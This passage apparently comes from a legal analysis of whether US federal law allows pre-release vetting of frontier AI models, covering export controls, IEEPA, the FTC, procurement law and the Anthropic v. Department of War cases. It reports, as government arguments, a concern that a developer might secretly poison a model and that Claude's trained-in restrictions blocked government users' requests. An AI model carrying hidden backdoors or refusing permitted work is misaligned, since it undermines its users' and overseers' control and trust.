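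It was harder to predict how a court would rule on the major questions argument. Export controls deal with foreign countries, so the government could invoke Justice Kavanaugh's foreign affairs exception. But if BIS can require a license whenever a foreigner uses American software remotely, it can regulate most of the cloud-computing industry, and a judge might well ask where Congress had authorized that.

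The case ended without a ruling because Legion dropped it once the government restored foreign access to the models, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. Diana Shutzer, one of Legion's lawyers, said that every business building on American AI still faced the threat of "arbitrary disruption". The next company to receive such a letter can make the same arguments, and the government can again lift its order before a judge rules.

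### Why Americans lost access too

The order did not bar Anthropic from serving American citizens or permanent residents, but they lost access to Fable 5 because the company could not quickly identify them among its users. If it had known every user's nationality, it could have kept the model running in the United States that evening, and Commerce could not have objected under export law.

This is a fragile basis for vetting, because a developer that expected such a letter could check passports or residency documents before letting anyone use its most capable model, much as banks check new customers' identities. That would be expensive and unpopular, and difficult for a free chatbot with hundreds of millions of users. It would be easier for a model sold to a few thousand businesses, although those businesses would have to keep their own foreign employees from using it.

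The gap between the legal power and its effect might also matter in court. According to Sacks, the administration first asked Anthropic to fix Fable 5 or withdraw it, and turned to export controls when the company refused. He accused Anthropic of putting "the continued offering of the consumer model" ahead of safety. A challenger could use such remarks to argue that officials wanted a domestic recall and used a foreign-trade law because no domestic law provided for one. The government would reply that it had always been concerned about foreign spies, and that Anthropic was responsible for its own inability to identify its customers.

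The nationality test also cut off the UK AI Security Institute while it was evaluating the models. Allied governments lost access too, and Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* reports that they had been using Mythos to find weaknesses in their own critical systems. A rule designed for vetting would presumably give testers access before anyone else.

### Could BIS turn licensing into routine vetting?

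Instead of sending private letters, BIS could publish a rule that lists the weights of every closed model whose cyber abilities pass a certain threshold, requires a license to export them, and exempts any model that CAISI has tested. Mayer Brown suggests a modest version of the listing, in which BIS would use its holding category for newly controlled items and state the technical features that concern it. Developers would then at least know which models were controlled.

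As a control on weights, such a rule would have a reasonable chance in court if BIS followed the identification process in section 4817 or found another basis in ECRA. It would also lead nearly all large developers to choose CAISI testing, because they employ many foreign researchers and could not easily do without them. A foreign researcher who works directly with the weights may be receiving controlled technology. If so, the developer would need either a license or a CAISI test for its own staff, possibly while it was still building the model.

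That would amount to requiring access for government testers, the third of the five duties, without a statute that expressly requires it. BIS could also get notice and test results by asking for them in the license application. Licensing would create a waiting period too, since the developer could not proceed until BIS had answered.

These conditions would all apply only to exports, so a developer would not have to meet them for a release to Americans alone. If BIS used the presence of foreign employees to delay domestic releases, the rule would begin to look like the disguised recall that a challenger could have alleged in June. Controls on weights could also make it very hard for American developers to hire the foreign talent they depend on, Rozenshtein warns.

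The exclusion for published material leaves another gap. A developer that keeps its weights secret would have to deal with BIS, but it could apparently move them outside the regulations by posting them for anyone to download. This is especially bad for safety because nobody can recall weights that thousands of people have copied, whereas a company can switch off a closed model, as Anthropic did within hours.

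The military-intelligence rule would not work as a testing system either, because BIS reviews applications under it with a presumption of denial. That presumption makes sense when the customer may be the GRU, but it would make little sense for a developer whose model had passed its tests.

### What the November chip rule implies

In November 2026 BIS addressed remote access again, this time for chips. Chinese companies that could not import advanced American chips had been renting time on them in other countries' data centers. The rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on November 19 and is meant to stop this.

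The license requirement applies to the chip, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains. BIS did not declare that renting a computer over the internet is an export. A company needs a license to export advanced chips if it knows they will go into a data center that supplies significant computing power to firms based in China or in other countries under a US arms embargo. BIS set a numerical threshold for "significant". The requirement also applies if a data center switches to such customers after the chips arrive. Data centers that already served them got 90 days to obtain a license.

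In contrast to what happened in June, BIS's general rule tied the control to a physical object that crosses a border, published the threshold and invited comments for 60 days. BIS would have had less need for this approach if it were confident that remote access is itself an export, so the rule gives some support to Legion's side. The support is limited, because BIS may simply have found chips easier to police than customer accounts. Morrison Foerster also says that the rule contains contestable statements about the legality of earlier remote-access arrangements, which suggests that BIS has not given up on a broader reading of its powers.

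The same document formally repealed the AI Diffusion Rule, including its classification for model weights. That classification was the only entry on the control list written for frontier models, and the government removed it five months after telling Anthropic that two such models needed a license. BIS will have to create a new entry or send another letter to control the next model.

A President might try to use the chip rule's method and allow chip exports only to data centers that run vetted models. This could affect developers that rely on data centers abroad. But a company that trains its model on chips in Texas and offers it to customers in Ohio has not exported the chips. Under BIS's older view of remote access, it has not exported the model either.

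## Do emergency powers or existing regulators authorize it?

In *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models*, Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues (2024) at the Institute for Law & AI, a legal think tank, reviewed eleven groups of federal laws, including some far-fetched options, to see whether the government could track and license frontier models without new legislation. They concluded that it could not, but that several laws could support part of such a system. Besides the DPA and export controls, they thought the emergency sanctions law IEEPA and the consumer-protection powers of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) were among the most promising. These laws give some support to notice and reporting duties, but almost none to an order that stops an American company from releasing a general-purpose model to Americans.

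### Sanctions powers under IEEPA

To use IEEPA, the President must first declare a national emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes wholly or largely from abroad. The U.S. Code's *International Emergency Economic Powers* then lets the President investigate, regulate or prohibit dealings in property in which a foreign country or foreign national has "any interest". The President may do this through licenses, and may require anyone to report on such a dealing under oath, "either before, during, or after" it happens. Willful violations carry up to 20 years in prison.

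IEEPA may be a better basis than export law for regulating sales to foreign customers. It covers transactions as well as exports, so the government would not have to prove that using a model over the internet is an export. The Treasury's sanctions on Russia already restrict some cloud-based services, according to the Harvard Law Review. Bullock and colleagues suggest that the President could require American developers to undergo safety evaluations before selling subscriptions abroad. The tariff ruling would not settle whether this is lawful, since a safety evaluation is not a tax.

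Biden's 2023 order used IEEPA more mildly. To carry it out, the Commerce Department proposed in January 2024 that American cloud companies verify the identity of their foreign customers and report any whose purchase could result in a powerful model that might help with cyberattacks. Bullock and colleagues observe that this caused much less controversy than the reporting duty based on the DPA. Because the customers were foreign, the proposal met IEEPA's requirement of a foreign interest.

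When an American developer releases a model to Americans, that foreign interest is usually missing. The government could argue that foreign investors, such as SoftBank of Japan, which owns part of OpenAI, supply it. But foreigners own shares in nearly every large American company, so this argument would let the President require licenses for most of what those companies sell. A court would almost certainly want clearer authorization from Congress.

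IEEPA also contains the Berman Amendment, the exemption that limits section 4817 of ECRA. It bars the President from using IEEPA to regulate, "directly or indirectly", the import or export of "information or informational materials" in any medium. A chatbot's written answers seem to be information. Model weights are a harder case because no human can read them, and Bullock and colleagues consider it unclear whether the exemption covers sending them abroad. The exemption does not protect certain exports that the government already controls under other laws, but BIS's control list no longer has an entry for model weights.

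Ball and Frazier quickly dismiss IEEPA as a law the government would have to stretch, and they are right about domestic releases. But for foreign sales, IEEPA reasonably supports notice and reporting requirements. Its licensing power could arguably also support requirements for testing, waiting periods and approval, if the Berman Amendment does not prevent them.

### The 2019 supply-chain order

In May 2019 President Trump used IEEPA to issue Executive Order 13873 on foreign threats to American information and communications technology. It lets the Commerce Department block or set conditions on transactions involving technology from companies that a foreign adversary owns, controls or has jurisdiction over. In 2024 the department used this power to ban US sales of antivirus software from Kaspersky, a Russian company.

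Commerce could make a similar argument about a Chinese AI model. If an American bank wanted to buy a service from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, the department could in principle forbid the deal until federal testers had examined and approved the model. That would cover all five duties. But the power depends on where the technology comes from. Harvard Law Review notes that the order targets imports and requires officials to identify a foreign adversary, which makes it a poor basis for restricting Anthropic.

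The Berman Amendment can block emergency restrictions even on a Chinese company. In August 2020 Trump relied on the 2019 emergency to ban dealings with the Chinese owner of the video app TikTok. That fall, two federal judges blocked the restrictions, partly because users' videos were informational materials. Congress passed a law aimed at TikTok in 2024, and the Supreme Court upheld it in January 2025. The President therefore needed Congress even where the foreign interest was obvious, though a court might treat a model's answers differently from videos that people make and share.

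### Section 606 of the Communications Act

Section 606 of Title 47 of the U.S. Code, sometimes called an internet kill switch, lets the President close "any facility or station for wire communication", or have the government take it over, after proclaiming a state or threat of war. A separate power over radio stations and certain electronic devices requires only a national emergency. Franklin Roosevelt issued an order on the use and control of radio stations three days after the attack on Pearl Harbor.

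The best argument for using section 606 is that frontier models reach their customers over wires. The Office of Rep. Eshoo's *Preventing Unwarranted Communications Shutdowns Act* quotes a Senate committee, which wrote in 2010 that the President could use the section to "shut a network down". Brookings' *Could Donald Trump claim a national security threat* makes the same point about the internet. If the President can close a data center, the argument goes, he can take the milder step of letting it stay open on condition that the developer submits its models for testing.

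That step is difficult because both powers have limits. The wire power requires a state or threat of war, and it ends no later than six months after the war or threat does. The device power is available in more situations, and Bullock and colleagues accept that its definition of a device could arguably include most computers and servers. But the device must also be suitable as a navigational aid beyond five miles. Congress clarified the power in 1951 to cover equipment that might help an enemy navigate, which is very different from a server running a chatbot.

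Section 606 also does not let the President examine what a computer is running. The President may suspend or amend communications rules only in ways the Federal Communications Commission lawfully could, and the commission has no general authority over AI models. During a war, the President might close a data center to stop an attack, which would delay a release. But the section does not support a routine duty to notify, report, provide access, wait or obtain approval. Bullock and colleagues call its use against AI "completely unprecedented" and think it unlikely.

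### The Federal Trade Commission

Without declaring an emergency, the President could rely on agencies that already regulate businesses. *How Agencies Can Deploy Existing Statutory Authorities To Regulate Artificial Intelligence* (Center for American Progress, 2024) urges them to use all the powers they have. The FTC has the broadest powers, because section 5 of the FTC Act prohibits "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" across most of the economy. A practice is unfair if it is likely to cause consumers substantial injury that they cannot reasonably avoid and that its benefits do not outweigh.

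The FTC could argue that releasing an untested model with strong hacking abilities meets this definition. Ordinary people can't do much to protect their bank from a new kind of attack, and the commission can act on likely harm before anyone is hurt. Bullock and colleagues describe a similar approach to data security, in which the FTC sued companies with weak protections, arguing that section 5 requires reasonable security, and settled most of the cases on terms that included outside audits. In several cases the company had to delete models it had built with illegally collected data.

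An FTC settlement with an AI developer could require it to test future models, give outside auditors access, or delay a release until the audit was complete. But the settlement would bind only the company that signed it, and the FTC would first need a credible case that the company had broken the law. The commission would have to show that the harm to consumers outweighs the benefits of a model that millions may find useful. Commentators cited by Bullock and colleagues call section 5 an "awkward tool" for national-security risks such as weapons development, which the FTC has not traditionally handled.

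Deception would be easier to prove. If a company tells customers that it tests every model for dangerous capabilities and then skips the tests, the FTC can sue over the false statement. But a company can avoid this by making no such promise.

The FTC has to follow an unusually slow procedure, which Congress set in 1975, to impose a general rule against unfair practices. It must publish an advance notice before proposing the rule, find that the practice is prevalent, and offer an informal hearing where participants can sometimes cross-examine witnesses. A rule against impersonating businesses and government agencies drew little opposition but still took from December 2021 to February 2024, long enough for a developer to release several generations of models.

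In 2024 the FTC tried to avoid the slower 1975 procedure by issuing a rule under its powers over unfair competition. The rule would have banned nearly all noncompete agreements, which stop employees from moving to a competitor. A federal court in Texas set it aside before it took effect, holding that the commission had no power to issue it.

#### Demanding reports

Section 6(b) of the FTC Act is more useful for vetting. It lets the commission order companies to file annual or special reports and answer written questions, even if it does not suspect them of wrongdoing. In September 2025, the FTC sent such orders to seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and xAI, about chatbots that act as companions. It asked, among other things, how they tested for harmful effects before release.

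An order asking every frontier developer for its planned release dates and cyberattack test results would be a fairly small step from there. In some ways section 6(b) is a better basis than the DPA, because the FTC does not have to connect its questions to national defense, the power does not expire every few months, and the statute expressly allows annual reports. A developer could object that the commission was gathering intelligence for the security agencies rather than studying business practices, so the FTC would need a credible purpose of its own.

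That supports the first two duties. Section 6(b) covers only reports and answers, so it does not let FTC staff run an unreleased model or delay its release.

### What Congress wrote for drugs

In May 2026 Kevin Hassett compared AI vetting with drug approval, a system Congress built in stages after disasters. In 1937 a liquid medicine containing a poisonous solvent killed more than 100 people. The company had not tested it for safety. The next year Congress required manufacturers to send the FDA evidence that a new drug was safe. They could normally start selling it after 60 days if the agency did not object.

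The 1938 law combined notice, reporting and a waiting period. In 1962, Congress began requiring the FDA's positive approval before a drug could be sold, after the sedative thalidomide had caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies, mostly abroad. The FDA did not create this requirement by reinterpreting its older powers.

Congress has settled questions about drugs that it has left open for frontier models:

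| Question | New drugs | Frontier models |
|---|---|---|
| Does release require approval? | Yes. A company may not sell a new drug in interstate commerce without it. | No statute requires it. |
| What must the company show? | The drug is safe and effective for its stated use, based on well-controlled studies. | Congress has set no standard. |
| How long may the review take? | 180 days, unless the agency and the company agree on longer. | Congress has set no period. The 30-day limit in Executive Order 14409 applies to a voluntary review. |
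| Who decides? | The FDA, which company fees help to fund. | CAISI tests by agreement and cannot approve or reject a model. |

A President could copy the drug system's procedures into an executive order, but the order would lack the ban on unapproved sales, which is what makes companies follow the procedures.

The FDA has power over some AI because software can be a medical device if its maker intends it for diagnosing or treating disease. The agency has authorized more than 1,000 devices that use AI, and it can require anything up to full approval for such products. But a general assistant does not become a medical device merely because some customers ask it about a rash. The Supreme Court refused to let the FDA extend its drug powers to tobacco, so an attempt to extend them to chatbots would very likely fail.

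Hassett's comparison to drug approval also has a practical problem. A drug trial can test whether a pill lowers blood pressure because the company has said what the pill is for. A frontier model has no single use, so Congress would have to decide which dangers matter and how much of each is acceptable.

### Cars, banks and securities

Approval before sale is less common in American regulation than Hassett's example suggests. Carmakers do not need it, because they certify that their own vehicles meet safety standards written by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration. The agency can order a recall if it finds a defect, and since 2021 it has required companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving systems. It can therefore regulate the AI that steers a car, and even take it off the road, but it has no such power over a developer whose model writes emails or finds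 software flaws.

Bank regulators come closer to the third duty, access for testing, because they can examine outside companies that perform certain services for banks. If a bank used a frontier model to keep its accounts, examiners might have grounds to inspect the developer's work. But they would inspect it to protect the bank, probably after the model's release, and they would have no grounds to inspect a developer that didn't provide such services to banks.

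The Securities and Exchange Commission can require companies that sell shares to the public to disclose important risks. A developer preparing to go public might have to tell investors about an alarming test result if it threatened the business. This duty only covers what investors are told, and the commission has no power to judge whether the model is safe.

### Agencies that can test or help, but not compel

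The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, helps others defend their computer systems. Ball and Frazier point to a power that applies when a "specific significant incident is likely to occur imminently". Using this power opens a federal response fund, which can pay for work such as looking for weaknesses in a local government's network. Ball and Frazier think the wide release of a model with strong hacking abilities would probably qualify.

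That reading is open to doubt, because a new capability is not yet a specific incident. Even if it is right, the money goes to the possible victims, and CISA gets no authority over the developer. A 2022 law directs the agency to require operators of critical infrastructure to report serious cyberattacks, but it covers attacks that have occurred, not products that have yet to be released. CISA could make good use of vetting results, but it could not require the vetting.

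NIST, which houses CAISI, employs people who know how to test models, but Congress created it to develop measurements and standards, not to regulate companies. In a 2020 law on AI, Congress told NIST to write a "voluntary" risk-management framework. An agency with power over some group of companies could require them to meet NIST's standards, but NIST can't, so its own statutes support none of the five duties.

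### Why agencies must usually ask for comments first

Even if an agency had a suitable power, the APA would usually require it to take public comments on a proposed vetting rule and explain its final choice. A substantive rule must then normally wait at least 30 days before taking effect. Congress requires these steps because the officials who write binding rules are not elected. Comments also help agencies catch mistakes. For example, an agency might propose to test the final version of every model two weeks before release, then learn from comments that developers keep changing their safeguards until the last few days.

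An agency can skip the comments for "good cause", such as a danger that leaves no time for them, and the APA also exempts military and foreign-affairs functions. Bullock and colleagues recount that BIS waived the usual 30-day delay in October 2023 when it restricted chips that Nvidia had redesigned to stay within earlier export limits. An agency might use the good-cause exception for one dangerous model due out next week, but it would struggle to use it for a permanent vetting system, because it can foresee that developers will keep releasing models.

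An executive order does not remove these steps. The President is not an agency under the APA and can sign an order without asking for comments, but an agency that writes a binding rule to carry out the order must normally still follow these steps.

### Can the President direct independent agencies?

Until 2026, a President who wanted the FTC to demand test results might have had to persuade its commissioners. Congress gave the five commissioners seven-year terms and let the President fire them only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". The Supreme Court upheld that protection in *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935).

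In March 2025 Trump fired the commission's two Democratic members, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, because their service did not fit his priorities. Slaughter sued. On June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court upheld her removal 6 to 3 in *Trump v. Slaughter* and overruled whatever remained of *Humphrey's*. Chief Justice Roberts reasoned that the FTC uses executive power when it writes binding rules, enforces them and sues companies. He concluded that because the Constitution gives that power to the President, the President must be able to fire those who use it on his behalf.

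The decision directly concerns the FTC, but the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) concludes that the President can probably now fire members of dozens of similar commissions without cause. But in *Trump v. Cook*, decided the same day, the Court ruled against Trump's attempt to remove a Federal Reserve governor. The Congressional Research Service says that decision upheld the governors' protection from removal, while the National Constitution Center's *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director* calls it a narrow ruling about her chance to answer the charges.

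Trump had already tightened his control over independent agencies with a February 2025 order that told them to submit draft regulations for White House review, except those on monetary policy, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Reins in Independent Agencies* (2025). After *Slaughter*, a commissioner who refuses to cooperate also risks dismissal. A President who wants the FTC to send section 6(b) orders to frontier developers can now expect it to do so.

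By letting the President fire commissioners, *Slaughter* gives him more control over how the FTC uses its powers, but it does not add to them. The commission still has no authority to approve AI models, and it must still follow the procedures Congress has set. The Congressional Research Service points out that the Supreme Court has never questioned general rules of this kind, and suggests that Congress could add others, such as requiring more than a simple majority of commissioners to approve an action.

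The decision may even make judges less willing to read a regulator's powers broadly. Justice Gorsuch, who joined the majority, wrote separately that Congress might never have given these commissions so much power if it had known that Presidents would control them. He urged the Court to enforce the nondelegation and major questions doctrines more firmly in response. If other justices agree, an FTC vetting rule could face a more skeptical court than it would have when the commission was independent.

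## Can vetting be made a condition of federal contracts?

An agency with no power to regulate a developer can still refuse to buy from it. In *Perkins v. Lukens Steel Co.* (1940), the Supreme Court said that the government, like a private business, may choose its suppliers and set the terms on which it buys. The President can therefore require tests of the models that federal agencies purchase. A contract that requires tests of the models a company sells to everyone else is much harder to justify. Courts also disagree about how far the government may go against a company that rejects its terms.

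### What the procurement act allows

The Federal Property and Administrative Services Act of 1949 lets the President set the purchasing policies he considers necessary to carry out the act. The act's stated aim is to give the government an "economical and efficient" system for buying property and services. Presidents have used this power to issue orders on inflation, labor relations, wages and vaccines, and courts have had to decide how closely such orders must relate to economy and efficiency.

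In 1978 President Carter asked companies to keep their wage and price increases below certain limits. Most businesses could ignore the request, but a company that wanted a federal contract worth more than $5 million had to certify that it was complying. Unions sued, and the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the requirement in *AFL-CIO v. Kahn* (1979). The court looked for a "sufficiently close nexus" between the requirement and the aims of the Procurement Act, and found one because contractors that held down their prices would charge the government less. It did not regard the limits as compulsory, since nobody has a right to a federal contract. But it warned that its decision did not give the President unlimited power.

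The D.C. Circuit applied this test loosely in 2003, when it upheld George W. Bush's order that contractors tell their employees they need not join a union. The judges admitted that the order's connection to efficiency might seem remote.

*Chamber of Commerce v. Reich* (1996) limited the conditions a president can attach to federal contracts. President Clinton had barred agencies from contracting with companies that permanently replaced striking workers, arguing that such companies have longer strikes and less experienced staff. Federal labor law allows employers to hire permanent replacements, and the D.C. Circuit held that Clinton could not use contracts to take that right away. The court thought he was regulating the labor relations of thousands of companies, which went beyond choosing contractors carefully.

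The 2021 vaccine mandate for contractors divided the courts more deeply. Contractors employ roughly a fifth of American workers, and President Biden argued that vaccinated workers would miss fewer days and cost the government less. The Ninth Circuit accepted this argument in *Mayes v. Biden*, a ruling it later vacated, but the Fifth, Sixth and Eleventh Circuits rejected it. The Sixth Circuit reasoned that the Procurement Act is meant to make government purchasing efficient and does not give the President power over everything that might make a contractor's staff more productive. The Eleventh Circuit thought that agencies could set conditions for particular purchases, but that Congress had not authorized a general health rule for everyone who sells to the government.

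Courts continued to disagree after the mandate ended. When contractors and states challenged Biden's $15 minimum wage for contractors, the Tenth and Fifth Circuits sided with the government and the Ninth Circuit ruled against it. The Supreme Court has not settled the question, so the outcome of a challenge to a vetting clause could depend on where the developer sues.

### Two possible vetting clauses

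Suppose the President told agencies to put one of these clauses in every contract for AI:

1. Any model sold to the government must pass government testing.
2. A company that sells to the government must submit every model it releases, to anyone, for government testing.

The first clause should survive under any of these decisions, including the Sixth Circuit's. Checking goods before buying them helps a buyer avoid paying for ones that don't work, and the Army has long tested rifles before ordering them. The clause could even include all five duties. An agency could ask for notice of a new model, the company's own test results and access for its testers, then wait a month and refuse to buy. But these duties would apply only to the sale, so the developer could release the same model to the public on the day testing began.

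The government would defend the second clause by arguing that hackers will use public models against federal networks, so testing those models saves money on network security. *Kahn* gives this argument some support, because Carter's limits applied to a contractor's prices in general, not just those it charged the government. But the saving in *Kahn* came through the price of things the government was buying. Here it would come from testing a model the government may never buy, to prevent an attack that may never happen. By the same reasoning, the President could make a company that sells trucks to the Army submit all its family cars for federal approval, because car crashes cost Medicare money.

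*Reich* also weakens the case for the second clause, though less than it first appears to, because the D.C. Circuit relied on a conflict with labor law and no statute gives developers a right to release untested models. But the Fifth, Sixth and Eleventh Circuits rejected the vaccine mandate without relying on such a conflict. If a court regards approval of AI models as a major question, it is unlikely to find that a law about government purchasing authorizes the President to require it.

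A narrower condition would be easier to defend. If a developer sells the Navy a model and offers the public a version with the same weights, an enemy could study the public version to learn how to trick the Navy's. The Navy would have a good reason to ask for notice before the public release, and perhaps for a chance to test the public version. A power to veto the release would go well beyond what the Navy needs as a customer.

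Either clause would apply only to companies that want federal business. A developer could avoid the second by giving up its government sales, or perhaps by setting up a separate company to handle them. The government would also normally have to publish a significant change to its purchasing rules for comment at least 60 days before it took effect.

### What the purchasing rules require now

Federal agencies must already vet some of the AI they use. Two memoranda that the Office of Management and Budget issued in April 2025 cover most civilian agencies. One requires an agency to test "high-impact" AI, such as a system that helps decide who receives benefits, before using it. An agency that cannot inspect a vendor's model may test it by sending it questions. The other directs agencies to write contracts that let them keep testing and monitoring the AI they buy. In December 2025 the office added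 a requirement that language models sold to agencies be truthful and ideologically neutral. These rules apply to the AI that agencies use and don't require developers to submit anything before a public release.

On June 5, three days after the executive order on voluntary testing, Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which covers military and intelligence agencies. It requires "rigorous security and functionality measures", including testing, for the AI these agencies adopt. It gave the Pentagon, the National Security Agency and the Director of National Intelligence 120 days to submit standard test methods for review. But it also requires agencies to get the most advanced models to their staff "without delay", so testers may have little time.

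The memorandum is stricter about who controls a model after the sale. Agencies must ensure, by contract or otherwise, that no company can switch off, degrade or materially change an AI system that troops depend on unless the government approves. As far as the law permits, they must also end contracts with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" at odds with the memorandum's policies. This covers subcontractors too. An agency head may grant a waiver of up to a year, for example to let testing continue, but must report it to two of the President's advisers.

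Many observers saw the termination rule as a response to the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*. Breaking Defense pointed out that the waiver made it possible for the National Security Agency to keep using the company's Mythos model.

A developer that repeatedly blocked tests of a model it was selling to the Pentagon could probably lose its contracts under this rule, because testing is one of the memorandum's policies. The memorandum does not extend the requirement to models the developer sells only to other customers. It proposes joint red-team exercises, but only with "willing" companies.

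### The case of Anthropic v. Department of War

The dispute with Anthropic tested what the government may do when a supplier refuses its terms. In its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled almost entirely for the company.

The Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, began using Anthropic's Claude models in 2024. It gave the company a top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million. That fall it told Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its usage restrictions but kept those on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. The company had no technical means of enforcing these two restrictions on military systems and could not see what the department was doing with Claude.

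On February 24, 2026, Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree or face either a supply-chain-risk designation or the DPA. Amodei publicly refused on February 26. The next afternoon, Trump announced on social media that every federal agency must stop using Anthropic's technology, though departments that needed time to replace it had up to six months. A little over an hour later, Hegseth ordered the designation. He added that no company doing business with the military could "conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic", even on work unrelated to defense.

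#### The statute and the government's defense

Hegseth made the designation formal on March 3 under 10 U.S.C. 3252, which Congress passed in 2010 out of concern about attacks on military networks. The statute lets the Secretary exclude a supplier from sensitive national security systems if an "adversary" might sabotage or otherwise subvert them. He must first consult other officials, find in writing that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available, and tell Congress which ones he considered. The statute does not let him exclude a company from other agencies' work or tell defense contractors to cut all ties with it.

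The government defended the designation on three main grounds:

- Anthropic had refused a contract term, which is not speech, and the Pentagon would have seen the same risk if the company had kept quiet.
- The Pentagon could no longer trust Anthropic, which might secretly "poison" a future version of Claude to enforce its own moral views.
- Judges should defer to the Pentagon's predictions about national security.

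The government first claimed that Anthropic might shut Claude off during a military operation, but dropped that claim after the company showed that it could not access a model once the Pentagon had installed it. The government also conceded that no statute supported Hegseth's order to defense contractors.

#### Why the government lost in California

Judge Rita Lin ruled on August 27 that the government had punished Anthropic for its speech. Much of the evidence came from the Pentagon's own memorandum, which said that the company's risk level had risen partly because Anthropic was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". No one at the Pentagon had called the usage restrictions a security risk in the two years they had been in place. The day after the designation, the official who wrote the memorandum told Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal, which is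 hard to reconcile with suspecting the company of sabotage.

Courts usually give the government more freedom when it deals with its contractors than when it regulates the public. Lin held that this leeway did not apply, because a permanent ban across the government and a boycott by private companies went far beyond ending a contract. In her view, the government was using its sovereign power to make an example of one company. She added that the government would have lost even under the more lenient test.

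Anthropic also won on due process, because the government had given it no notice or chance to respond before labeling it a security risk. Lin found that section 3252 targets covert acts, and that a supplier doesn't become an adversary by arguing openly about contract terms. Hegseth had also skipped required steps. His letters to Congress did not discuss less intrusive measures, and the risk assessment came from the official who was negotiating with Anthropic, not from the intelligence official named in the regulations.

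Testing played a part in the ruling. The Pentagon and outside cloud companies test each new Claude model before the military uses it, and the government offered no evidence that those tests would miss a poisoned version. That made it harder to argue that the Pentagon urgently needed to exclude the company without a hearing.

Anthropic argued that Trump had no authority under the Constitution or any statute to tell every agency to stop using its products, but Lin held that the company had not shown this. A President can therefore probably tell agencies what to buy, as long as neither his reason nor his method is unlawful.

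Lin set aside the designation and Hegseth's order to contractors, and permanently enjoined the government's measures. The government doesn't have to buy Claude and may still end its contracts with Anthropic by lawful means. The government had appealed her preliminary injunction of March 26 to the Ninth Circuit, which put the appeal on hold at both sides' request until the D.C. Circuit ruled in a parallel case.

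#### The parallel case in Washington

The Pentagon had also excluded Anthropic under a second law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Companies must challenge such exclusions in the D.C. Circuit, so Anthropic had to bring two lawsuits. The laws look alike but differ in ways that helped the government:

| | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 (the 2018 act) |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause the harm? | "an adversary" | "any person" |
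| What counts, besides sabotage? | Acts that "otherwise subvert" a system | Acts that "otherwise manipulate" a product |
| Must the company get notice first? | The statute does not require it | Yes, unless national security is urgent |
| Who won? | Anthropic, on August 27 | The Pentagon, on September 25 |

In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for a 2–1 majority that the Pentagon had ample grounds for the exclusion. He noted that Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude and that these had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. Lin had discussed one such incident, involving the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention's use of the ordinary commercial model, and found nothing malicious.

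The two courts also disagreed about the Constitution. The D.C. Circuit held that the Pentagon excluded Anthropic for refusing a term it considered essential, not for the company's views on regulation. In March, the Dorf on Law blog post *Is the Government Punishing Anthropic for Speech?* (2026) had similarly argued that refusing a contract term is not itself speech, even when the company explains its principles, though it left open whether demanding a custom model might compel expression. The distinction is sound, but it doesn't account for a memorandum in which the Pentagon complained about the company's statements to the press. On due process, the D.C. Circuit thought prompt notice and a chance to object afterward were enough.

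The majority read "manipulate" to mean skillful control, even without a bad motive. CCIA, a technology trade group that had supported Anthropic in court, warns in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that this reading could turn ordinary license terms into security risks. Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she thought Congress had been concerned with "nefarious actors" who use deception, and Anthropic had been open about its restrictions. In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) faults the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own record describes different threats.

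The Pentagon's side also has a reasonable concern. Joel Thayer, who had filed a brief for the government, accepts in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026) that national security should not end judicial review. But he argues that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty a military faces when a vendor keeps control over lawful uses of its product. That is a good reason to buy from another vendor, but it does not justify barring a defense contractor from using Claude for its payroll.

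On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The court had not decided whether to rehear it by November 20, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it probably would. He based this on three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings for the executive branch.

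### Could the government punish a developer for refusing tests?

If a developer sells a model to the Pentagon but won't let government testers examine it, both courts would allow the Pentagon to stop buying it. Under the D.C. Circuit's reading of the 2018 act, the Pentagon might also exclude the developer from its supply chain, including as a subcontractor, by arguing that it cannot rule out hidden restrictions in a model it has not tested. The Pentagon would still have to find that less intrusive measures, such as testing by an outside firm, were not reasonably available.

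The government's position is much weaker if the developer cooperates on the Pentagon's model but refuses to submit a separate one that it sells only to the public. The 2018 act deals with risks to the technology that agencies buy or use, and they do neither with the public model. Officials who excluded the developer would be using a purchasing law to control a product they weren't purchasing. If they did so just after the developer's chief executive had criticized government testing on television, a court could infer retaliation, as Lin did.

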